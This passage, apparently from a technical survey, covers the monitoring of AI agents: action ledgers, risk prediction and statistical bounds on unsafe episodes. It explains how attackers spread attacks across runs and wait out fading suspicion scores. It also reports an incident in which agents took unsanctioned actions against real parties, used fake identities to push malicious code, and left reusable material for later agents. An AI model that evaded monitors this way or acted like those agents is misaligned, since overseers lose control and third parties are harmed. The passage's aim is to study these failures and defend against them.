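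On policies that combine several facts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden side task, the ledger averaged 0.777, rereading by the same model averaged 0.706, and rereading by a larger model averaged 0.713. Most of the gain came from one policy, which forbids email to any address the user has not mentioned. Without that policy, the ledger would average 0.757 and rereading by the same model would average 0.745. Rereading also did about as well as the ledger when the model first listed the relevant actions, but the model had to make a new list for every policy.

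The ledger's clearest advantage is that it saves tokens. Checking eight policies on one SHADE-Arena trace took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the trace for each policy. The ledger used fewer tokens in total from the second policy on. This comparison applies when policies arrive one at a time, because a model given several at once could check them in one reading.

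A good ledger keeps each action together with its recipient, amount or file. The chronological accounts kept these details with 71% of 611 actions, while a version with fixed headings did so for only 30%. In one example, the version with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount needed to apply a spending policy.

Ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long outputs or in the text of messages. On traces of agents operating a computer, the ledger scored 0.770 and rereading scored 0.896. On two policies about what messages revealed or whether the user had asked for an action, the ledger trailed by 0.127. Some ledgers also omitted whether the agent or the user had taken an action, which led to false alarms. For the document agent, the main risk is that the ledger's writer, who does not know the policy, leaves out the file's label. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend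 keeping the original traces because later checks that rely on the ledger cannot use facts it omits.

They also had the writer read each trace whole, so their tests don't show how well a ledger written one window at a time would work. A firm could have a model write an entry for each window and append it to the ledger. This should lose less information than a running summary because later windows would not rewrite earlier entries.

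### When the work continues in another run

The same problem arises between runs if an agent keeps a memory. On Monday, the document agent could read the confidential file and save a summary to its notes. On Tuesday, a new run could load the notes and email them to an outsider. Each run complies with a policy that applies to each episode separately. The firm would need a policy that covers both runs and a monitor that can link them.

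*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly find new tasks, carry them out and save what they learned. Most safeguards reset with each run, but the agent's memory persists. An attacker can therefore spread an attack over several runs so that no single run contains all of it.

Let *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ be everything the monitor receives in each of *n* runs, including any memory the agent loads. The paper's main result is that if this whole sequence has the same probability distribution during an attack as during harmless work, the monitor can't tell the two apart. It therefore detects the attack exactly as often as it raises a false alarm. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of such attacks also flags 95% of the harmless work.

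The assumption is demanding, and Wu and colleagues stress that it does not follow merely from starting afresh. The document agent doesn't meet it, because Monday's read and Tuesday's email look ordinary separately but reveal the violation together, so a monitor that remembers Monday can detect it. When the assumption holds, even perfect memory of what the monitor received would not help. The monitor would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of where each note came from. If such evidence appears in every attack and never in harmless work, a monitor that checks it makes no errors, but it prevents harm only if it checks before the action.

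The paper also warns that small risks accumulate. A safeguard that fails in 5% of runs has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 runs if its failures are independent. The paper's tests did not follow this pattern. With an ordinary safeguard that started afresh in each run, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of 5-run sequences and in 6.2% of both 10-run and 20-run sequences.

### Why a fading risk score is not enough

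An obvious remedy is to carry a suspicion score from run to run and let it fade if nothing else happens. If *r*ᵢ is the risk found in run *i* and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, the carried score is

Ξᵢ = max(*r*ᵢ, *γ*Ξᵢ₋₁).

The system blocks risky actions while the score is at or above a threshold *θ*. After evidence of size *ρ* ≥ *θ*, and with no new evidence, the block ends after

⌊log(*ρ*/*θ*) / log(1/*γ*)⌋ + 1

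runs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With *ρ* = 0.8, *θ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet run and to 0.392 after two, so the block ends after two. Slower fading only lengthens the wait. With *γ* = 0.99 it lasts 47 runs, which may not be long for an agent that works unattended. The waiting time doesn't depend on how long the loop continues, so a patient attacker can always outlast it.

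Wu and colleagues tested this with 200 attack sequences for each length of wait. The fading score blocked every attack when there was one quiet run before the final action, but 97.0% succeeded when there were two. A score that did not fade blocked every attack, even after four quiet runs.

A fading score would be wrong for the document agent's policy even without an attacker. If the policy covers all runs that share a memory, a confidential file the agent read on Monday is still confidential on Friday. The automaton captures this because its state changes only when a relevant event occurs.

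A score that never fades can also block ordinary work. Wu and colleagues gave their system no way to clear the score, and when they tested the effect, no sequence completed all of its tasks. They suggest letting an authorised person clear a specific restriction, but never lifting it just because time has passed.

Their complete system, LoopHarness, also checks where tasks come from, protects the memory against tampering and limits the number of suspicious irreversible actions. The paper proves that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

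*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*,

however many runs take place. Here *B* is the budget for suspicious actions, *m* is the largest number of irreversible actions in one run, and *δ* is the minimum probability that the system catches an unauthorised action that its fixed rules would allow. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and *δ* = 0.5, the limit is 8. The value of *δ* is an assumption about the monitor, and if it were 0.05 the limit would rise to 44.

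In tests with 1,000 attack sequences, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against simpler arrangements. Agents using LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks. But the researchers designed each type of attack to break a condition that one part of LoopHarness checks. The tests therefore show that these checks work as intended, but are weaker evidence about attacks the designers did not anticipate.

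## Predicting the rest of an episode from its beginning

A monitor that has kept the document agent's whole history can report at step 76 that the agent has not yet broken the policy. The firm would also like to know how likely a violation is in the remaining 124 steps. The history alone can't establish whether one will occur, but the firm can estimate the probability from traces of earlier episodes. The calculation resembles the one for unseen steps in a gap, except that these steps haven't happened yet, so better logging couldn't remove the uncertainty.

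### From a prefix to a probability

The usual method reduces a prefix to one of a few risk states. For the document agent, the policy automaton's three states will do, renamed "no exposure", "exposed" and "violated". The firm then counts how often the agent moved between these states in past traces. If 200 of the 4,000 steps that began in "no exposure" ended in "exposed", the estimated probability of that move is 0.05. Suppose that the same kind of count gives 0.10 for the move from "exposed" to "violated":

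| State before the step | No exposure | Exposed | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This model is an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and "absorbing" means the chain never leaves "violated". If *P* is the matrix in the table, the last column of *P*ʰ gives the probability of reaching "violated" from each state within *h* steps.

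An exposed agent avoids a violation for ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so its risk of a violation is about 65%. An agent that starts in "no exposure" has a probability of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 of still being in that state after ten steps, and a probability of 0.250 of having become exposed without violating the policy. Its risk of a violation is the remaining 0.151, or about 15%.

| Steps ahead | Risk from "no exposure" | Risk from "exposed" |
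|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 41% |
| 10 | 15% | 65% |
| 20 | 40% | 88% |
| 50 | 85% | 99% |

Neither prefix contains a violation, and a sound monitor would return "undecided" for both. The probabilities add useful information, but they depend on how many steps ahead the firm predicts. A monitor that warns at 50% would flag the exposed agent when predicting ten steps ahead but not when predicting five.

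The Markov assumption also discards most of the prefix. An agent that read a confidential file one step ago gets the same risk estimate as one that read it 60 steps ago and has only formatted tables since.

### How much the task matters

*SafetyDrift* applies this method to 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool the agent has used, and whether the latest action can be undone. Twelve rules use this record to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An episode reaches "violated" when the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and taken an irreversible action.

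The researchers estimated a separate chain for each type of task:

| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% from any level |

Pooling the tasks gave a misleading result. In the combined chain, an agent at the mild level had a 46.3% risk within five steps, while one at the critical level had only 29.5%. This happened mainly because mild states were especially common in communication tasks, which all ended in violations. A firm that pooled its own traces could make the same mistake and watch the wrong episodes.

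The labels probably exaggerate the risk in communication tasks. They record that the agent called an email tool after accessing sensitive data, but not what the email contained. *SafetyDrift* acknowledges that an agent would still count as violating the policy if it removed personal details before sending a summary. The rules also partly ignore order. If an agent emails an outsider, then reads a sensitive file, then irreversibly deletes something, the rules label the episode "violated" even though nothing sensitive left the firm.

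On 72 test traces, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, falsely flagged 11.8% of safe traces, and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. A monitor that simply flagged every communication and data-handling task, without reading any steps, would match these detection and false-alarm rates. Across all 357 traces, it would detect 180 of 186 violations (97%) and falsely flag 20 of 171 safe traces (12%). The test set had nearly the same mix of tasks and outcomes, so the result does not show that the monitor learned much beyond which types of task were risky.

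The comparison with the language-model judges also has weaknesses. Three steps of context raised detection from 52.6% to 57.9% and false alarms from 38.2% to 47.1%, but that is only two more detections and three more false alarms, too few to establish any effect. *SafetyDrift* nevertheless concludes that context made the judge more likely to raise an alarm without making it better at telling safe traces from unsafe ones. The tasks also differed, because the judge had to decide whether a step was a violation, whereas the Markov monitor predicted later violations and used the same rules that had produced the labels.

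### Why every agent eventually violates the policy

*SafetyDrift* also reports that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This result follows from how the paper defines its states, and would hold for almost any agent modelled this way.

The same thing happens in the three-state example. An exposed agent has a 10% chance of violating the policy at each step and can't return to "no exposure". Its probability of avoiding a violation for *h* steps is therefore 0.9ʰ, which approaches zero as *h* grows. By the same reasoning, an agent in "no exposure" must eventually become exposed. The expected time to a violation is 10 steps from "exposed" and 30 from "no exposure".

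*SafetyDrift* attributes the result to its rule that data exposure and tool use can never decrease. That rule isn't enough by itself, because an agent could stay at the mild level forever. The result also requires a positive probability of moving up from every level and no other state in which the chain can end. The model has no state for "task finished", so it treats an agent that stopped after eight steps as one that would have continued indefinitely.

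Adding that state changes the eventual risk. Suppose the document agent finishes with probability 0.10 at each step, whether or not it is exposed, and the other moves keep their probabilities. An exposed agent is then equally likely to finish or to violate the policy first, so its eventual risk is 50%. An agent in "no exposure" becomes exposed before finishing with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third, so its eventual risk is about 17%. *SafetyDrift* advises using the risk within the expected length of a task, because real agents stop when they finish their work.

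### What early intervention costs

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents ProbGuard, a system that learns a Markov chain from past traces and intervenes when the predicted risk is too high. The chain's states come from the safety rule. For a rule against running a microwave with a fork inside, four states record whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on. A fifth marks the end of the task, so the model can give an eventual risk below 100%. In the paper's example, the risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. A monitor with a 5% limit would therefore intervene before the agent switched the microwave on.

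Some dangerous moves may never occur in the training traces. ProbGuard allows for this by estimating the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of recorded moves from *i*, *n*ᵢⱼ is the number that went to *j*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. If the agent made 30 moves from a state with three possible successors and never moved to the unsafe one, the estimate is 1/33, or 3%, rather than zero.

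With enough traces, ProbGuard guarantees that its estimated risk is probably close to the true risk. Keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would have required between 530 and about 100,000 traces per household task tested. Wang and Sun used 30 per task, so the guarantee did not apply. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states contain everything that matters for the prediction, which more traces cannot ensure.

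They tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Acts when predicted risk exceeds | Unsafe episodes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
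| Warn | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent cut unsafe episodes by 94%, but it also cut completed tasks by 82%. Warnings were a better compromise, cutting unsafe episodes by 65% and completed tasks by 20%.

ProbGuard also predicted violations by a simulated self-driving system, which did not use a language model. When the monitor required at least a 30% chance of remaining safe, it raised no false alarms, but some of its warnings came less than half a second before the violation. Requiring a 70% chance gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the monitor then flagged every safe run too, so its alarms did not help distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

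### Reading risk from a model's representations

Hand-written states work only if someone knows in advance which facts matter. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns risk states from a language model's internal activations as it reads a trace. This model is separate from the agent, so the method doesn't require access to the agent's own internals. *TRACES* is unrelated to the compression system TRACE.

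The first stage learns recurring patterns in these numbers. One pattern tended to appear when a tool returned irrelevant web pages and the agent carried on regardless. Of the steps that activated it most strongly, 96.7% came from unsafe traces. The second stage tracks how the patterns change from step to step and produces a risk score for each prefix.

Training needs only one label per complete trace. The method pushes scores towards zero throughout safe traces. In unsafe traces, it gives early prefixes little weight and favours higher scores for later prefixes than for earlier ones. A rising score therefore results partly from the training, and an early score of 0.2 does not necessarily mean a 20% risk.

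The researchers measured how well the scores separated unsafe traces from safe ones before the traces ended. On ATBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the better version scored 82.2 out of 100, compared with 62.9 for the best alternative and about 50 for guessing. The same version flagged 93.9% of unsafe traces when given them in full, but only 47.5% before they ended, so about half of its detections came too late to change the outcome.

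The share of unsafe traces flagged early can mislead without a measure of false alarms. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model flagged 53.7% of them early, more than this version of TRACES, but it flagged nearly everything and its overall accuracy was 49.5%.

### Sampling possible continuations

Another approach is to run several continuations of the current episode and count how many break the policy. This requires no Markov chain, and each continuation can use the full prefix. At step 76, the firm could start 20 copies of the document agent from its current context in a test environment, let them continue, and run the policy automaton on each result. If 13 copies emailed an outsider, the estimated risk would be 65%.

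*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a system that includes sampling-based prediction. A language model labels the events in an episode, and a separate program checks the labels against rules written in temporal logic. A predictor estimates the risk of a future violation, and another component can change the agent's input or replace its output before the violation occurs. The paper reports that this significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance.

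In controlled tests, language models became less accurate at checking rules as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. This may also explain why extra context helped the judge in *SafetyDrift* so little. When TRAC did the temporal reasoning and language models did only the labelling, even small models matched or outperformed much larger ones that judged traces on their own.

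Sampling is weak evidence when violations are rare. If each continuation has a 1% chance of containing a violation, there is an 82% chance that 20 independent continuations contain none. The test environment must also supply realistic tool results without sending real emails. If the agent behaves differently because it recognises the environment as artificial, running more continuations will repeat the error.

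### Interrupting at the right moment

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can stop an agent at the right time. The benchmark contains 1,139 synthetic traces that all lead to a hazard. Each trace is marked at the first visible sign of risk and at the action that would make the harm irreversible. A monitor reads the trace one turn at a time and succeeds if it interrupts after the first sign but before the irreversible action, and names the correct type of risk.

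GPT-4o had the highest success rate of 16 models, at 40.74%. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61% of traces and too late in only 0.44%. An early interruption still prevents the harm in these traces, but the monitor has acted before there was any evidence, so it would presumably also stop many safe episodes that begin the same way. The benchmark contains no safe traces, so it can't measure how many.

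The high rate of early interruptions may partly reflect a reaction to alarming words. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and counted how many premature interruptions moved into the correct period. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 115, while QwQ-32B, which started with almost as many premature interruptions, corrected 27. The researchers conclude that the closed models they tested follow the developing risk better than the open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 115 corrections were only about 16% of its premature interruptions, so alarming words explain a minority of them.

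There are also reasons to be cautious about the ranking. GPT-4o produced the first set of labels for the correct timing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the second. People agreed with 90.4% of the resulting labels, but GPT-4o may still have had an advantage because it helped produce them. Stronger models have also appeared since.

### Controlling false alarms over a whole episode

False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 64% of safe 20-step episodes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to control the false-alarm rate over the whole episode instead.

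Their method starts with any program that scores each step. They designed it to predict whether an agent will answer a question correctly, but the same procedure could distinguish safe episodes from unsafe ones. After *t* steps, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in each type of episode:

*M*ₜ = *p*(scores so far | unsafe) / *p*(scores so far | safe).

If *M*ₜ is 8, these scores are eight times as likely in an unsafe episode as in a safe one. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from labelled examples. It then records the highest value that *M*ₜ reaches in each of a separate set of safe episodes. To limit false alarms to 5%, it sets a threshold that at most about 5% of safe episodes would ever exceed, allowing for sample size. Using the highest value accounts for repeated checking, whatever the episode's length.

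The procedure sets a threshold that guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that no more than 5% of safe episodes will ever trigger an alarm. At 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 safe calibration episodes. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. The guarantee does not require accurate scores, but if the scores are poor, the method will detect few unsafe episodes.

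In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of information, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their method flagged 78% of unsuccessful runs and 31% of successful ones. Without calibration, the same scores flagged 84% of unsuccessful runs but also 60% of successful ones. The experiments covered mathematics and question answering, and the researchers mention detecting unsafe behaviour only as a possible future application.

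### False alarms and missed violations

A limit on false alarms does not limit the number of unsafe episodes that pass unnoticed. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 episodes are unsafe. The monitors below all falsely flag 5% of the safe episodes, so all meet the same guarantee:

| Unsafe episodes flagged | Unsafe episodes left unflagged | Share of unflagged episodes that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.2% |
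| 100 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 190 | 2.0% |

The last monitor is useless. Since 2% of all episodes were unsafe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can control missed detections instead by swapping the roles of safe and unsafe episodes. The method then tests for evidence that an episode is safe, and limits how often it wrongly clears an unsafe one. The firm would have to calibrate it on unsafe episodes, which are scarce. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 unsafe episodes. If one in 10,000 episodes is unsafe, the firm would need about 590,000 ordinary episodes to find that many. If it instead used violations provoked in tests, the limit would apply only to similar violations.

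A limit on missed violations doesn't by itself determine how safe the cleared episodes are. If the method clears 10 of the 200 unsafe episodes and 90% of the safe ones, about 0.1% of cleared episodes are unsafe. If it still clears those 10 unsafe episodes but only 5% of the safe ones, the share is 2%, the same as before the check. The firm needs to know both error rates and how common unsafe episodes are. Related statistical methods can bound the overall rate of unsafe episodes as more episodes accumulate.

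### When the agent or its work changes

All these predictions assume that future episodes will resemble the ones used to build the monitor. A change of task can make this assumption false even if the agent stays the same. In the three-state example, if a new kind of work lowers the chance that an exposed agent contacts an outsider from 10% to 2% per step, its ten-step risk falls from 65% to 18%, but the old monitor would still report 65%.

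*SafetyDrift* offers little evidence about new tasks. The researchers ran each of the 40 tasks about nine times and split the traces by type and outcome, so the training and test sets probably contain runs of the same tasks. ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each household task and would need new traces for a new one. Li and colleagues made a more demanding test by training their system on ATBench and applying it without retraining to two other benchmarks:

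| Test set and training data | Early separation | Unsafe traces flagged early | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSE-Safety, trained on the same benchmark | 76.9 | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| ASSE-Safety, trained on ATBench | 62.7 | 54.2% | 69.3% |
| ASSE-Security, trained on the same benchmark | 96.9 | 56.3% | 95.0% |
| ASSE-Security, trained on ATBench | 69.7 | 78.8% | 77.1% |

Early detection probably increased because the system raised more alarms of every kind. The scores became much worse at separating safe traces from unsafe ones, and accuracy fell. Li and colleagues nevertheless count the increase as a success.

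There is even less evidence about new agents. *SafetyDrift* compared Claude Sonnet with 19 runs of Claude Haiku on some of the same tasks. The chance of moving from mild to violated was similar, at 11.9% for Sonnet and 11.6% for Haiku. This is consistent with the task mattering more than the model, but 19 runs of a model from the same company can't establish that. Sampling continuations adapts more easily to a new agent, because that agent generates them. E-valuator's guarantee would require fresh calibration data.

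An intervention can also change the behaviour that the monitor predicts. ProbGuard's warnings changed the agent's behaviour, reducing unsafe episodes from 40.6% to 14.1%. But ProbGuard's Markov chain came from earlier traces and stayed fixed during the test. If a warning lowered an exposed document agent's risk from 10% to 1% per step, its true ten-step risk would be about 10%, but the monitor would still report 65% and keep warning it. The agent could also respond to a blocked email by trying a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

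Retraining a monitor on recent logs can make it underestimate the risk of not intervening. Suppose a monitor blocks nine out of ten forbidden emails, and the log counts only the delivered ones as violations. The estimated chance of a violation from the "exposed" state would fall from 10% to 1% per step. The retrained monitor would predict a ten-step risk of about 10% and might stop intervening, and the violations would then return.

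Counting blocked attempts as violations solves this problem for emails, but not for episodes that the monitor stops earlier, because nobody knows what those agents would have done next. The firm could find out by letting a random share of flagged episodes continue in a test environment where the agent cannot send anything outside.

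## From clean episodes to a bound on the rate of unsafe ones

A firm that has read hundreds of the document agent's episodes without finding a violation has no examples of violations to build a predictor from, but it can still calculate an upper bound on how often the agent breaks the policy. Surgeons have the same problem when they want to know the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had.

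### The rule of three

Suppose the agent breaks the policy in a share *p* of its episodes, independently from one episode to the next. The firm picks *n* episodes at random, reads every step and recognises every violation. The probability that all *n* episodes are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

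*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in 1983, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to the medical literature of 1975.

| Clean episodes | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
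| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series included a patient who lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. The smaller series had higher bounds because they provided less evidence, not because their surgeons were more dangerous.

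The "95%" means that if the agent's true violation rate were 1% or more, the firm would get 300 clean episodes at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the firm believed beforehand. If the firm starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, after 300 clean episodes it should expect 33 violations in the next 10,000. If it starts with the Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, it should expect 17.

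*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) criticises such priors because they can give conflicting advice, and recommends using what is known about the event instead. It also warns against using cautious upper bounds in later calculations: "It is better to be candid than conservative". For example, if a firm has an upper bound of 1% and therefore hires enough reviewers to handle 100 violations in 10,000 episodes, it is planning for nearly the worst rate consistent with its evidence.

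The bound also doesn't show that any particular episode is safe. The firm knows that the 300 episodes it read were safe because it read them in full, but it knows much less about the next one. At a rate just under 1%, the next 10,000 episodes would include almost 100 violations, and the bound doesn't show which episodes would contain them.

### What partial reading costs

Most firms can't read every step. Let *d* be the probability that a review flags an episode if the episode is unsafe. It combines the chance that the reviewer reads the violating steps with the chance that the reviewer recognises them. A randomly chosen episode is then both unsafe and flagged with probability *pd*, so *n* clean verdicts put a limit on *pd* instead of *p*. Dividing by *d* gives

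*p* ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *d*.

With 300 clean verdicts on 200-step episodes, the bound varies greatly:

| How the firm checks each episode | *d* | Upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every step and recognises every violation | 1 | 1.0% |
| Reads every step with a sensitivity of 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| Reads 20 random steps, for a violation that takes one step | 0.1 | 9.9% |
| Reads 20 random steps, for a violation that takes two steps | 0.0095 | None |

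The last row is for the document agent's policy, where a sample reveals a violation only if it includes both the confidential read and the email. Even if every episode were unsafe, the firm would get 300 clean verdicts 5.6% of the time, so its evidence can't rule out any rate of unsafe episodes at the 95% level.

The firm can get a better bound from the same effort by reading fewer episodes in full. Reading 300 full episodes covers 60,000 steps, as does reading 20 random steps from each of 3,000 episodes. Both plans give a bound of 1.0% for violations that take one step. For the two-step policy, full reading still gives 1.0%, but sampling gives about 10%.

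Researchers in other fields make similar corrections. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises readers who find "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, relate how much trust successful tests can justify to the chance that testing will reveal a program's faults.

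The firm also has to estimate *d*, which adds uncertainty. Suppose it plants violations in 100 test episodes and the review catches 10. The estimate is 0.1, but that result is also consistent with values as low as about 0.055. Using 0.055 raises the bound from 10% to 18%, and the combined confidence falls to 90% because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

If the review finds a violation, the firm has to count it. One violation in 300 fully read episodes raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

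### Steps, stages and episodes

It is tempting to count steps instead of episodes because there are so many more of them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the usual conversion. If a program fails on each input with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is how a 5% failure rate becomes a 51% chance of at least one failure in 14 runs. But the formula requires failures to be independent and *p* to stay constant. Consider 1,000 episodes of 14 iterations each. A 5% failure rate means 700 failures among the 14,000 iterations, and the share of unsafe episodes depends on where they fall:

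| Distribution of the 700 failures | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| One in each of 700 episodes | 70% |
| Independent | about 51% |
| Seven in each of 100 episodes | 10% |
| Fourteen in each of 50 episodes | 5% |

If each episode has *L* steps and a share *q* of all steps violate the policy, the share of unsafe episodes lies between *q* and the smaller of *Lq* and 100%. Violations are likely to cluster within episodes because the steps of an episode share a task and a context. If an agent wrongly concludes early on that it is allowed to delete files, it may delete several.

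Counting steps can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the firm reads five episodes of 12,000 steps each and finds nothing unsafe. Treating the steps as 60,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.005% per step, but five clean episodes give an upper bound of 45% per episode. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, therefore uses episodes as trials and warns that correlated actions don't count as additional independent trials. Episodes may not be independent either, for example if they share a memory.

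The same problem arises when an episode passes through several stages. If each of four stages complies 75% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 32% for the whole episode. With no assumption about how failures coincide, the whole-episode rate could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) narrows this range by measuring how often stages comply together. On data from one four-stage pipeline, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%.

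They also measured how often two agents fail together across 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference.

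This matters for firms that have one copy of a model review another's work. If each copy fails in 10% of episodes, both fail in 1% when the failures are independent and in about 9.5% when there is a 90% overlap. A firm that estimated its reviewer's *d* on ordinary violations could therefore overestimate *d* for its own agent's violations.

### Ten of AISI's 122 runs

A recent incident shows how uneven such failures can be. *Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

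AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
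| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A person who read 20 of the 122 runs at random would have had about a 15% chance, C(112, 20) / C(122, 20), of seeing none of the 10 that contained unsanctioned actions. From 20 clean runs, they would have calculated an upper bound of 14% on the rate of unsafe runs. A bound calculated from a mixture of models applies only to that mixture, so this one would have been correct for the whole set, where the rate was 8.2%, but too low for Mythos 5, where it was 21%.

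The evidence that the five models with no recorded incidents are safe is also weaker than it might look from the table. Treated as one group, their 44 clean runs give an upper bound of 6.6%. But each model has only about nine runs, and nine clean runs of a single model give an upper bound of 28%.

The runs were also not independent. According to AISI, the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used this material. An incident in one run could make an incident in another more likely, so a calculation that treats the 122 runs as independent trials will seem more precise than it is.

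The 8.2% is weak evidence about ordinary use. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope, though some agents misbehaved without this error. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

AISI discovered the incident when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until the audit is finished, the lack of reported incidents in those evaluations resembles a set of clean verdicts with an unknown *d*.

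### Watching the results as they arrive

The rule of three assumes that the firm chose the number of episodes in advance. To show that the unsafe rate is below 1%, the firm needs 299 clean episodes in a row. Suppose it restarts the count after every violation and stops once it reaches 299. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, so the firm will pass after about 1,900 episodes on average. Even a firm with a much less safe agent will eventually pass if it keeps running episodes.

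This is an example of optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a person who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

An e-process avoids the problem. It is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis, such as "at least 1% of episodes are unsafe". The score is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whatever rule the firm uses to decide when to stop. In that case, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. This bound covers the whole run, so the firm can check the score after every episode and stop whenever it likes.

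The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and multiplying the original stake by 20 would take unusual luck. To build such a score, the firm can compare the 1% rate with a lower one that it hopes is closer to the truth, such as 0.1%. It starts at 1 and then multiplies the score by

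- 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, after each clean episode
- 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1, after each unsafe one.

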